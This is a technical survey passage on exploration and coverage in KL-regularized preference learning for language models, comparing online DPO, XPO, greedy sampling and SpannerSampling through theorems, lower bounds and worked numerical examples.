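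Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic algorithms in a simulation with six responses at $\beta=1$. Their regret curves were similar, though greedy sampling did slightly worse in the long run. Greedy sampling also converged at $\beta=1/2$ and $\beta=1/3$. The density ratio to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cannot exceed 2.72 at $\beta=1$ or about 20 at $\beta=1/3$, so these tests support the theorem only where its constant is moderate.

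### How better policies collect better data

The second stage of the two-stage algorithm works because an approximately right policy produces more informative pairs than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) extend this to many rounds of online DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* and call it the coverage improvement principle.

In the toy case, estimating the reward gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes 127 comparisons of A with B, which requires about 64,000 labelled pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A learner whose estimate is off by 0.2 in either direction answers B between 59% and 98% of the time. The share of pairs that compare A with B is then 17 to 240 times as large in its next batch as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

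To reduce the standard error to 0.02, the learner needs 12,700 informative comparisons. Sampling from a policy close to $\pi^*$ supplies them in about 71,000 pairs, while sampling from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would take 6.4 million. The corresponding shortfall in value drops from about 0.016 to 0.00016. The poor coverage of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ therefore raises the number of pairs needed only for the initial rough estimate, not for the precise one.

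Kim and colleagues prove this for policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)}$, where $\phi(y)$ is a known vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ has length at most $L$. A reward range of 1 corresponds to an $L$ of about $1/\beta$. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the variance under $\pi^*$ to the variance under the sampling policy. In the toy case, with one feature that marks B, the variance is 0.09 under $\pi^*$ and 0.001 under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the coefficient is 90.

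The theorem uses $C(r)$, the largest such coefficient over all sampling policies whose parameters lie within a distance $r$ of the optimal $\theta^*$. In each round, the learner draws $n$ new pairs from its current policy and runs DPO on that batch alone. If its parameters were within $r_k$ of $\theta^*$, they are afterwards within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(r_k)}{\lambda\,\beta^2\,n}$$

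up to logarithms, a power of $d$ and a factor for the flatness of the sigmoid. Here $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction under $\pi^*$. A smaller distance means better coverage, and better coverage reduces the distance further. If $n$ exceeds roughly $C(L)/\lambda$, the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the statistical limit of a batch with good coverage.

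To get within a distance $\epsilon_\theta$ of $\theta^*$, online DPO therefore needs on the order of

$$\max\left\{\frac{L^2}{\epsilon_\theta^2},\;C(L)\log\frac{L}{\epsilon_\theta}\right\}$$

comparisons in total, if $\lambda$ and $d$ count as constants. For learners that see only pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound of $C(L)/\epsilon_\theta^2$. In their hard problem, $\pi^*$ is nearly uniform, but $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is so lopsided that it rarely produces some of the responses.

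They call the difference an exponential separation in overhead, because coverage is multiplied by $1/\epsilon_\theta^2$ offline but only by a logarithm online. The separation in the total number of comparisons is smaller, because online DPO also needs $L^2/\epsilon_\theta^2$ comparisons. Its advantage over the offline lower bound therefore cannot exceed a factor of about $C(L)/L^2$.

The result agrees with the two-stage theorem when both are stated in terms of value. The KL divergence between two of these policies is at most the squared distance between their parameters, so the shortfall in value is at most $\beta\epsilon_\theta^2$. If we set this bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and take $L\approx1/\beta$, the term $L^2/\epsilon_\theta^2$ becomes $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, and coverage again enters as an additive term.

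However, the theorem also depends on $1/\lambda$, which can be extremely large. In the example with $\beta=0.01$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)=e^{-12.5}$, the optimal policy gives A a probability of about $10^{-38}$. The variance under $\pi^*$ is equally small, so the theorem requires batches of more than $10^{38}$ pairs. The theorem guarantees recovery of $\theta^*$ itself, and a nearly deterministic policy hardly ever produces the pairs of different responses needed to estimate it. Knowing that B is much better would be enough to achieve a good value.

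Overconfident policies cause a related problem. In the toy case, $C(L)$ is about 7,300 rather than 90, because the ball around $\theta^*$ also contains a policy that answers A only once in 80,000 draws. Sampling from this policy would be even less informative than sampling from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Kim and colleagues offer two refinements. If $C(r)$ grows fast enough with $r$, the batches can shrink from round to round, with one large batch at the end. The total sample size is then the first batch plus the last, up to constants. This suggests concentrating labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters.

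The other refinement draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution, computed before any labelling so that the data leave no response's features poorly estimated. Two rounds of about $dL^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons each are then enough, regardless of coverage or $\lambda$. The error $\epsilon$ here is weighted by the feature variances under $\pi^*$, so directions with little variance under $\pi^*$ contribute little. In the toy case, the fixed distribution gives A and B equal shares, as does the distribution that attains coverability. Computing the fixed distribution is a serious obstacle for language models, because it requires known features and a separate optimization over all responses to every prompt. The method also no longer relies on passive exploration, because the fixed distribution is chosen in advance to include rare responses.

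### Tests of repeated sampling

To test online DPO, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the annotator. Online DPO improved over five iterations. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the first iteration's data, levelled off early and then got worse.

In another experiment, on general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three iterations of online DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%.

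The two methods received similar amounts of training in both comparisons, but the online learner also received new labels in every iteration. By the end, it had five times as many labels as the offline learner in the first test and three times as many in the second. Some of its advantage may come from these additional labels. Neither test measured coverage, so the results are consistent with the coverage improvement principle but don't show that it caused the gains.

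The chat experiments also tested a prediction about REBEL, a method that fits the policy to numerical reward differences. REBEL measures each update from the previous policy instead of from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If every update were exact, the policy after $K$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{Kr/\beta}$, which concentrates on the highest-reward response as $K$ grows. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third iteration and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a corrected version reached 44.1% and was still improving. These results are in the predicted direction, but the differences are small and the published scores have no uncertainty estimates. A policy that concentrates on one response would also stop producing informative pairs.

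### Does a higher value mean better coverage?

Developers can estimate a policy's value much more easily than its coverage of $\pi^*$, so it would be convenient if one implied the other. For KL-regularized objectives there is such a link. Let $z=\pi^*/\pi$ be the density ratio and $M$ its largest value. Because $z$ averages to 1 under $\pi$, the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$ is the average of $z-1-\log z$. The chi-square divergence of $\pi^*$ from $\pi$ is the average of $(z-1)^2$. The quotient of these two expressions increases with $z$, hence

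$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\right]\le1+\kappa(M)\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta},\qquad\kappa(M)=\frac{(M-1)^2}{M-1-\log M}.$$

As the shortfall goes to zero with $M$ bounded, the coefficient approaches 1, which means perfect coverage. But $\kappa(M)$ is about as large as $M$ when $M$ is large. The toy case shows how much this matters:

| Probability of B | Shortfall in value | Chi-square coverage of $\pi^*$ | Bound |
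|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.253 | 8,100 | about 20,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.252 | 810 | about 2,080 |
| 0.1 | 0.193 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Between the first two rows, coverage improves tenfold while the value rises by only 0.001. A developer tracking the value would see almost no change during the part of training in which coverage improves most. The value becomes a useful guide to progress only after the policy starts producing the better response regularly.

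Without further information about $\pi$, the only general upper bound on $M$ for policies built from bounded rewards is $e^{2/\beta}$. Under this bound, a policy's value guarantees good coverage only if its shortfall in value is below about $\beta e^{-2/\beta}$, which is around $10^{-9}$ in the toy case. Passive exploration therefore cannot rely on the policy's value to guarantee good coverage at the start.

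### Which penalties and reference policies the theorems cover

The table compares the bounds on two responses with rewards 0 and 1, at a target of $\varepsilon=0.01$. It omits logarithms, powers of the dimension and constant factors, including those for the sigmoid. In the "even" case, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives each response probability $1/2$, and in the "rare" case it gives B probability $3.7\times 10^{-6}$.

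| Algorithm | Leading terms | $\beta=1$, even | $\beta=0.01$, even | $\beta=0.01$, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | $D^2/\beta^2+1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | 102 | 30,000 | 2.7 billion |
| Greedy sampling | $e^{2/\beta}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | 740 | over $10^{90}$ | over $10^{90}$ |
| Batched online DPO | $\big(C(L)+1/(\beta\varepsilon)\big)/\lambda$ | about 520 | over $10^{43}$ | over $10^{38}$ |
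| XPO | $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$ | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

With a strong penalty, every algorithm without a bonus has a useful guarantee, and XPO's guarantee is the weakest because its analysis does not use the fast rate. Any policy worth finding is then close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so exploration helps little.

At $\beta=0.01$ with an even reference policy, only the theorems for the two-stage method and XPO give usable bounds. The other two methods may still work well there. With greedy sampling, about half of the pairs would contain both responses, which would quickly identify the better one, but the theorem replaces the actual coverage of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the worst coverage that $\beta$ allows. A large first batch would likewise be enough for online DPO to identify B as better.

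When the better response is rare, every method without a bonus has to wait for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to produce it. The two-stage bound of 2.7 billion is far above the 134,000 rounds in the negative result, mostly because of the factor $1/\beta^2$. A tighter analysis still could not lower the bound to XPO's 20,000, because B would probably not have appeared within that many rounds.

Kim and colleagues report that standard implementations set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With a reward range of 1, $e^{1/\beta}$ then ranges from about 22,000 to more than $10^{43}$. At these settings the penalty alone guarantees almost nothing about coverage, so the case for passive exploration depends on how good the reference policy already is.

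Zhao and colleagues point to evidence that the reference model's coverage is often quite good. On open-ended chat, picking the best of several samples from the reference model competes with well-tuned reinforcement learning, and on mathematics the reference model can solve most problems given several attempts. When one sample in 50 is right, a few thousand labelled pairs contain many correct answers, and the learner can find them without a bonus. Xie and colleagues are aiming for outputs such as proofs that no existing model would write by chance. On those problems, a passive learner can collect labels for a very long time without ever comparing a correct proof with a wrong one.

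## Why learners that collect their own data still pay for coverage

An offline learner's guarantee depends on coverage because somebody else chose its data. An online learner chooses its own data and can try responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ almost never gives, yet XPO's bound still grows with coverability. One reason is that the learner can sample any response but still has to search for the good ones. The number of labels this search takes depends on the information the learner has about how the rewards of different responses are related. Even a learner that needs few labels may have to draw an enormous number of responses from the model before it finds the ones worth labelling.

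### Searching among unrelated responses

In a larger example, one prompt has 1,000 possible responses, one with reward 1 and the others with reward 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.001. At $\beta\approx0.11$, the optimal policy gives the good response a probability of about 0.9, the same as for B in the toy case. An optimistic learner in the toy case had only one alternative to A and switched to B in round 2, but here it has 1,000 candidates and no reason to try one before another. Coverability is 2 in the toy case and 1,000 here, if $\Pi$ contains every policy on these responses.

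Suppose for now that the annotator makes no mistakes and reports a tie when two responses are equally good. A learner that tests two new responses in each round finds the good one after about 250 rounds on average, and after 500 at worst. No strategy does better, because a round reveals the quality of at most two responses. After 100 rounds, a learner has at most a 20% chance of having tested the good response.

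A passive learner that samples from the uniform $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ takes about 500 rounds on average, because it often draws responses it has already seen. Deliberate exploration therefore only halves the number of rounds. It helps far more when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rarely produces the good response, but it cannot reduce the number of candidates.

Bradley–Terry labels make the search longer. A comparison between two bad responses is a coin flip, while the good response beats a bad one 73% of the time. If the learner accepts a 5% risk of discarding the good response, it needs about 25 comparisons to discard a bad response by testing it against another bad one with a standard sequential test. Testing half the candidates then takes about 12,500 labels. Halving the reward gap roughly quadruples this number, hence the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$.

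With many prompts, the learner may face many separate searches. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely prompts, each with $A$ responses, and labels on one prompt provide no information about the others. Each prompt appears in about $T/M$ rounds. By the classical lower bound for bandits, the regret on one prompt is at least of order $\sqrt{AT/M}$ for a suitably small reward gap. Adding over prompts gives

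$$M\sqrt{\frac{AT}{M}}=\sqrt{A\,M\,T}.$$

There are $N=A^M$ candidate reward functions, one for each way of placing the good responses, so $M=\log N/\log A$. The regret is therefore at least of order $\sqrt{A\,T\log N}$, up to a factor of $\log A$. Coverability equals $A$ in this problem, so the lower bound matches the $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}T\log N}$ that optimistic algorithms achieve. Xie et al. (2022) note this match, citing a lower bound for contextual bandits from Agarwal et al. (2012). A guarantee that depends only on coverability and class size cannot improve on this rate in general.

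The lower bound applies to reward without a KL penalty. With a fixed KL penalty, regret can grow logarithmically once the learner has good data, but the penalty gives no information about which response is good.

The difficulty arises for every class of deterministic policies, not just specially chosen ones. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with a needle-in-a-haystack argument. For one prompt, the coverability of such a class is the number of different responses its policies give. An adversary can place the reward on any one of these responses, and each sample tests only one. With noisy rewards, the same argument gives a lower bound of order $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ on the number of samples.

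### What the learner has to know about rewards

In these lower bounds, any response could be the good one. When rewards are linear in a few known features, XPO can learn from few comparisons even if coverability is very large. Low coverability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for XPO to learn efficiently.

In general reinforcement learning, low coverability is not even sufficient without some way of modelling rewards or values. Li proves this for agnostic learning, where the learner must compete with the best policy in $\Pi$ without further assumptions about the environment. The proof uses a combination lock with $H$ steps and two actions per step. The lock starts in a good state and stays there only while the learner follows one secret sequence of actions. Any wrong action moves it permanently to a bad state. The learner gets a reward of 1 at the end if every action was right, and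 0 otherwise.

$\Pi$ contains $2^H$ policies, each playing a fixed sequence of actions. Each step has only two states, so coverability is 2 if we count states, or 4 if we count state–action pairs.

If the learner could see the state, every failed attempt would show it which action was wrong, and it would open a 20-step lock after at most about 20 failures. Li hides the state behind random observations. Each step after the first has $2^{2H}$ possible observations, of which $2^H$ belong to the good state and the rest to the bad one. The learner does not know which observations belong to which state, and it almost never sees the same one twice. A failed attempt therefore reveals little more than that the whole sequence was wrong. Trying the sequences of a 20-step lock one by one takes about 524,000 attempts on average. A learner could do better by watching for repeated observations, which are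 more common in the good state, but the first repeat takes on the order of $2^{H/2}$ attempts.

By the theorem, every deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from $\Pi$ within 1/8 of the best needs a number of samples exponential in $H$ on some lock of this kind. This holds even if the algorithm can query any observation and action without having to reach them. Since $\log|\Pi|$ is about $0.69H$, no general guarantee can be polynomial in coverability, $H$ and $\log|\Pi|$ alone.

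In the lower bound, $\Pi$ still contains the optimal policy, because one of its policies plays the secret sequence. But the learner lacks a small class of value functions that contains the true one. The optimal value of an observation is 1 if it comes from the good state and 0 if it comes from the bad one, so the class must cover every way of dividing the observations between the two. At $H=20$, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 14, while the logarithm of the number of possible value functions is about 300 million. The 2022 regret bound of Xie and colleagues contains the larger number, so it does not contradict the theorem. Li also cites an algorithm by Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin that succeeds with polynomially many samples when coverability is low. The algorithm requires a class that contains the optimal value function and a simulator that can return to states the learner has visited.

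This obstacle does not arise in text generation. The next state is the text so far plus one token, so there are no random observations to hide what happened. If the 20 actions were tokens, every sequence would be a distinct response, and coverability would be $2^{20}$, which correctly reflects the difficulty. The KL-regularized closed form also turns each policy into a reward function, which explains why XPO needs only a policy class.

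For text with numerical rewards, the learner does not even need the optimal policy to be in $\Pi$. Consider one prompt, rewards between 0 and 1, and the distribution $\mu^*$ that attains coverability. The learner draws $n$ responses from $\mu^*$ and estimates the expected reward of every policy from the same data:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu^*(y_i)}\,r_i.$$

No weight exceeds $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, and the variance of a single term is at most

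$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu^*(y)}\right)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu^*(y)}\right]\le C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi).$$

By a standard concentration inequality, about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ responses are enough to estimate every policy's value to within $\varepsilon$ and pick the best. In the combination lock, the learner cannot use this method because it cannot sample good states without knowing the secret sequence. For text, the only obstacle is computing $\mu^*$, which is infeasible by enumeration for responses of realistic length.

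### Counting draws separately from labels

The bounds so far count labels and ignore how long the learner computes between them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count both. They study softmax policies

$$\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)/\beta},$$

where $\phi(y)$ is a vector of $d$ features. A language model fits this form if only the weights of its last layer can change and a whole response counts as one action.

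The learner can access responses only through a sampling oracle, which returns one response and its features per query, so it cannot list the responses or know their features in advance. A weak oracle samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a strong oracle samples from $\pi_\theta$ for any $\theta$ the learner chooses. $T_{\mathrm{comp}}$ is the number of oracle queries, and $T_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the number of responses for which the learner requests a reward. An algorithm's running time is at least $T_{\mathrm{comp}}$.

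The paper's coverage coefficient, written $C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\pi^*)$, is the largest density ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Despite the notation, this is the single-policy concentrability $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi^*)$, which does not depend on the best possible data distribution.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $Y$ possible responses, Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm that works on all problems with $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi^*)\le C$ needs either at least $Y/8$ rewards or a number of draws of order

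$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\right\}.$$

When $d\ge1/\beta^3$, the first term is never the smallest. If $C$ is also at most $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, a learner must either request rewards for a constant fraction of all responses or make about $C$ draws.

The proof hides one response $y^*$ with reward 1. The reference policy gives it a tiny probability $p$ and otherwise always returns a null response with reward 0. The features of $y^*$ are a secret unit vector $\theta^*$, and all other responses have features equal to zero. The learner can find $y^*$ in two ways:

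- It can keep drawing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which takes about $1/p$ draws.
- It can use the strong oracle and guess a $\theta$ that makes $y^*$ more likely. A guess of length 1 raises the probability by more than a factor of $e$ only if $\theta\cdot\theta^*>\beta$. For a random direction, this happens with probability at most $e^{-\beta^2d/2}$.

At $\beta=0.02$, the construction allows $p=e^{-25}$, so finding $y^*$ takes about 72 billion draws from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The optimal policy has a value of about 0.5, compared with 0 for the null response.

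Yet the learner needs very few rewards. Rewards are linear in the features, so responses with the same features have the same reward. After requesting the reward of one null response, the learner can discard every later response with the same features. When $y^*$ finally appears, the learner recognizes that its features are new and requests one more reward. Coverage thus determines how long the learner waits for an informative response, and the features determine how many such responses it has to label. If the learner could list all responses with their features, it would not have to wait.

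The lower bound applies to an adversarially chosen problem and assumes restricted access to the model. Real learners can also read the model's probabilities, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that a lower bound may be harder to prove when the oracle reveals them. The construction also has a single prompt, whereas in practice a hint in the prompt can make a rare answer much more likely. But changing the training loss cannot avoid the bound if the algorithm still explores by sampling from policies of this form.

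### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give a two-phase algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses only the weak oracle. Its number of draws is proportional to the coverage coefficient, but it does not need more rewards when coverage is poor.

In the first phase, the learner builds a small set of informative pairs, called a spanner:

1. It draws many pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each prompt and computes the feature difference $v=\phi(y)-\phi(y')$ of each pair.
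2. It checks whether $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ exceeds a threshold $\nu$. The matrix $\Sigma$ sums $vv^\top$ over the pairs kept so far, plus a small multiple of the identity. A large value means that the earlier pairs say little about the reward gap of this one.
3. If the value exceeds $\nu$, the learner requests both rewards and keeps the pair. Otherwise it discards the pair without requesting anything.

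The number of kept pairs stays small however many the learner draws. Each kept pair multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by more than $1+\nu^2$, and the determinant's growth is limited in $d$ dimensions, so at most about $d/\nu^2$ pairs can pass the test, up to logarithmic factors. More draws make the spanner less likely to miss a direction that matters for $\pi^*$, but they do not increase the number of rewards.

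In the second phase, the learner repeats these steps:

1. It fits a linear reward to all the data by least squares.
2. It draws a response $y'$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and predicts how much better or worse any other response $y$ would be. If the spanner does not cover the feature difference of $y$ and $y'$, it sets the prediction to zero.
3. It samples a second response from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ reweighted by $e^{(\text{prediction})/\beta}$. To do so, it draws repeatedly from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to its weight. This is called rejection sampling.
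4. It requests the rewards of both responses and adds them to the data.

Setting uncertain predictions to zero limits the number of draws that rejection sampling needs. Otherwise, an overestimated reward could produce a policy whose density ratio to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is far larger than that of $\pi^*$, and the learner would need many more draws to get an accepted one. The threshold $\nu$ is small enough that the remaining predictions are wrong by at most about $\beta$. The weights $e^{(\text{prediction})/\beta}$ are then within a factor of about $e$ of the right ones, so the density ratio stays within a constant factor of $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi^*)$ for most prompts. Optimistic algorithms instead raise uncertain predictions. SpannerSampling doesn't need to, because it has already searched for unfamiliar directions in its first phase.

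The algorithm returns one of its policies at random. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on average over this choice, it needs, up to logarithms,

$$T_{\mathrm{data}}\approx\frac{R_{\max}^2\,d^2}{\beta\,\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},\qquad T_{\mathrm{comp}}\approx C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi^*)\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\,T_{\mathrm{data}}^2.$$

Coverage affects only the number of draws. With $R_{\max}=1$, $d=10$, $\beta=0.11$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a coverage coefficient of 900, the formulas give about 9,000 rewards and 6 trillion draws. Raising the coefficient to 8,100, close to the largest possible at this $\beta$, increases the draws to about 55 trillion but leaves the number of rewards unchanged. Two-stage sampling achieves the same $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ rate for small $\varepsilon$ but needs more labels when coverage is poor.

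The guarantee carries over to preference labels if the learner fits the reward with the Bradley–Terry loss instead of least squares. The number of labels needed then grows by a factor exponential in $R_{\max}$, because the sigmoid is nearly flat where reward differences are large.

SpannerSampling is mainly of theoretical interest. The number of draws matches the lower bound in its dependence on coverage, but the factor $T_{\mathrm{data}}^2$ is large, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether it can be smaller. The algorithm also needs the coverage coefficient as an input. The policy it returns is a sampling procedure, not a retrained model, so every answer to a user again requires a number of draws proportional to the coefficient. In the example, estimating the normalizing constant with the published settings takes about two million draws per answer, while rejection sampling with exactly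 known weights would need only about 900.

### Why a better training loss is not enough

XPO, VPO and online DPO all explore by training a policy and sampling from it. Foster and colleagues call exploration proper if every response whose reward the learner requests is a fresh draw from some policy $\pi_\theta$ in the class. SpannerSampling is improper in both phases because it selects which draws from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to test in the first phase and samples from a modified policy outside the class in the second.

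Under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, no proper algorithm can both succeed with a polynomial number of rewards and run in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, even with the strong oracle. The hypothesis is a widely believed conjecture that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for certain logic problems. With rewards between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so SpannerSampling does run in time polynomial in these quantities.

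The proof builds an exploration problem from a logical formula with many clauses, each of which requires $k$ variables to have particular values. Each response stands for a clause, and the hidden parameter $\theta^*$ stands for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. An additional null response carries no information about the rewards, and $\pi_\theta$ almost always gives this response unless $\theta$ corresponds to an assignment that satisfies many clauses. A proper learner must therefore find such an assignment before it can collect useful data, and even finding an approximately best one is computationally hard. An improper learner can draw from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ until it gets a response other than the null one, and request the reward only then.

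This answers a question that Xie and colleagues left open when they introduced XPO. If the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can carry out XPO for every problem with softmax policies, although XPO needs few labels. The table shows the trade-off for numerical rewards between 0 and 1, with $\varepsilon\le\beta$ and without logarithms:

| Algorithm | Rewards | Draws from a model | Remaining obstacle |
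|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | On some problems, at least $\min\{C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi^*),e^{1/\beta}\}$, up to constants | Equal to the number of rewards | Poor coverage costs labels |
| XPO | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Two per round, plus any needed to minimize the loss | Minimizing the loss can be intractable |
| SpannerSampling | $d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\pi^*)$ times a polynomial | Every answer needs many draws |

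The hardness result covers only the worst case, so gradient descent on XPO's loss may still find good enough policies on the problems developers care about. The result also applies only to the policies that collect data, so a learner could explore with policies outside the softmax class and still train an ordinary softmax policy at the end. Foster and colleagues suggest looking for losses that produce other kinds of policies, for example by replacing the KL penalty.

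### Exploring token by token

The coverage coefficient compares whole responses, so it can grow exponentially with their length. If $\pi^*$ makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does, the ratio for the response is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Foster and colleagues therefore define a token-level coefficient, which is the largest ratio between the probabilities that $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ give to a single next token and equals 2 in this example.

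Foster and colleagues' multi-turn version of SpannerSampling takes advantage of the smaller coefficient. It works backwards from the last token to the first, fitting a softmax policy and collecting a set of informative partial responses for each position. To get more data about a partial response, the learner has the model continue it, which is easy for text because the learner can feed the model any partial response. The numbers of rewards and draws are both polynomial, and only the number of draws depends on the token-level coefficient. The exponents are much larger than for the original algorithm, and Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept. An action can also be a longer piece of text, such as one lemma in a proof.

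The improvement relies on the strong assumption that, at every position, the optimal next-token probabilities have the softmax form with known features of the text so far. Rewards that are linear in such features do not guarantee that this holds, because the best next token depends on everything that could follow it.

In the search example, suppose $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ picks each of 100 tokens from two equally likely options, and only one of the $2^{100}$ responses earns a reward. The token-level coefficient is at most 2, but without further information the learner still has to search through the responses. The theorem guarantees a fast solution only if the features identify which partial responses begin the rewarded one. Otherwise, satisfying the theorem's assumption for every possible rewarded response requires exponentially many features, and the bound grows accordingly.
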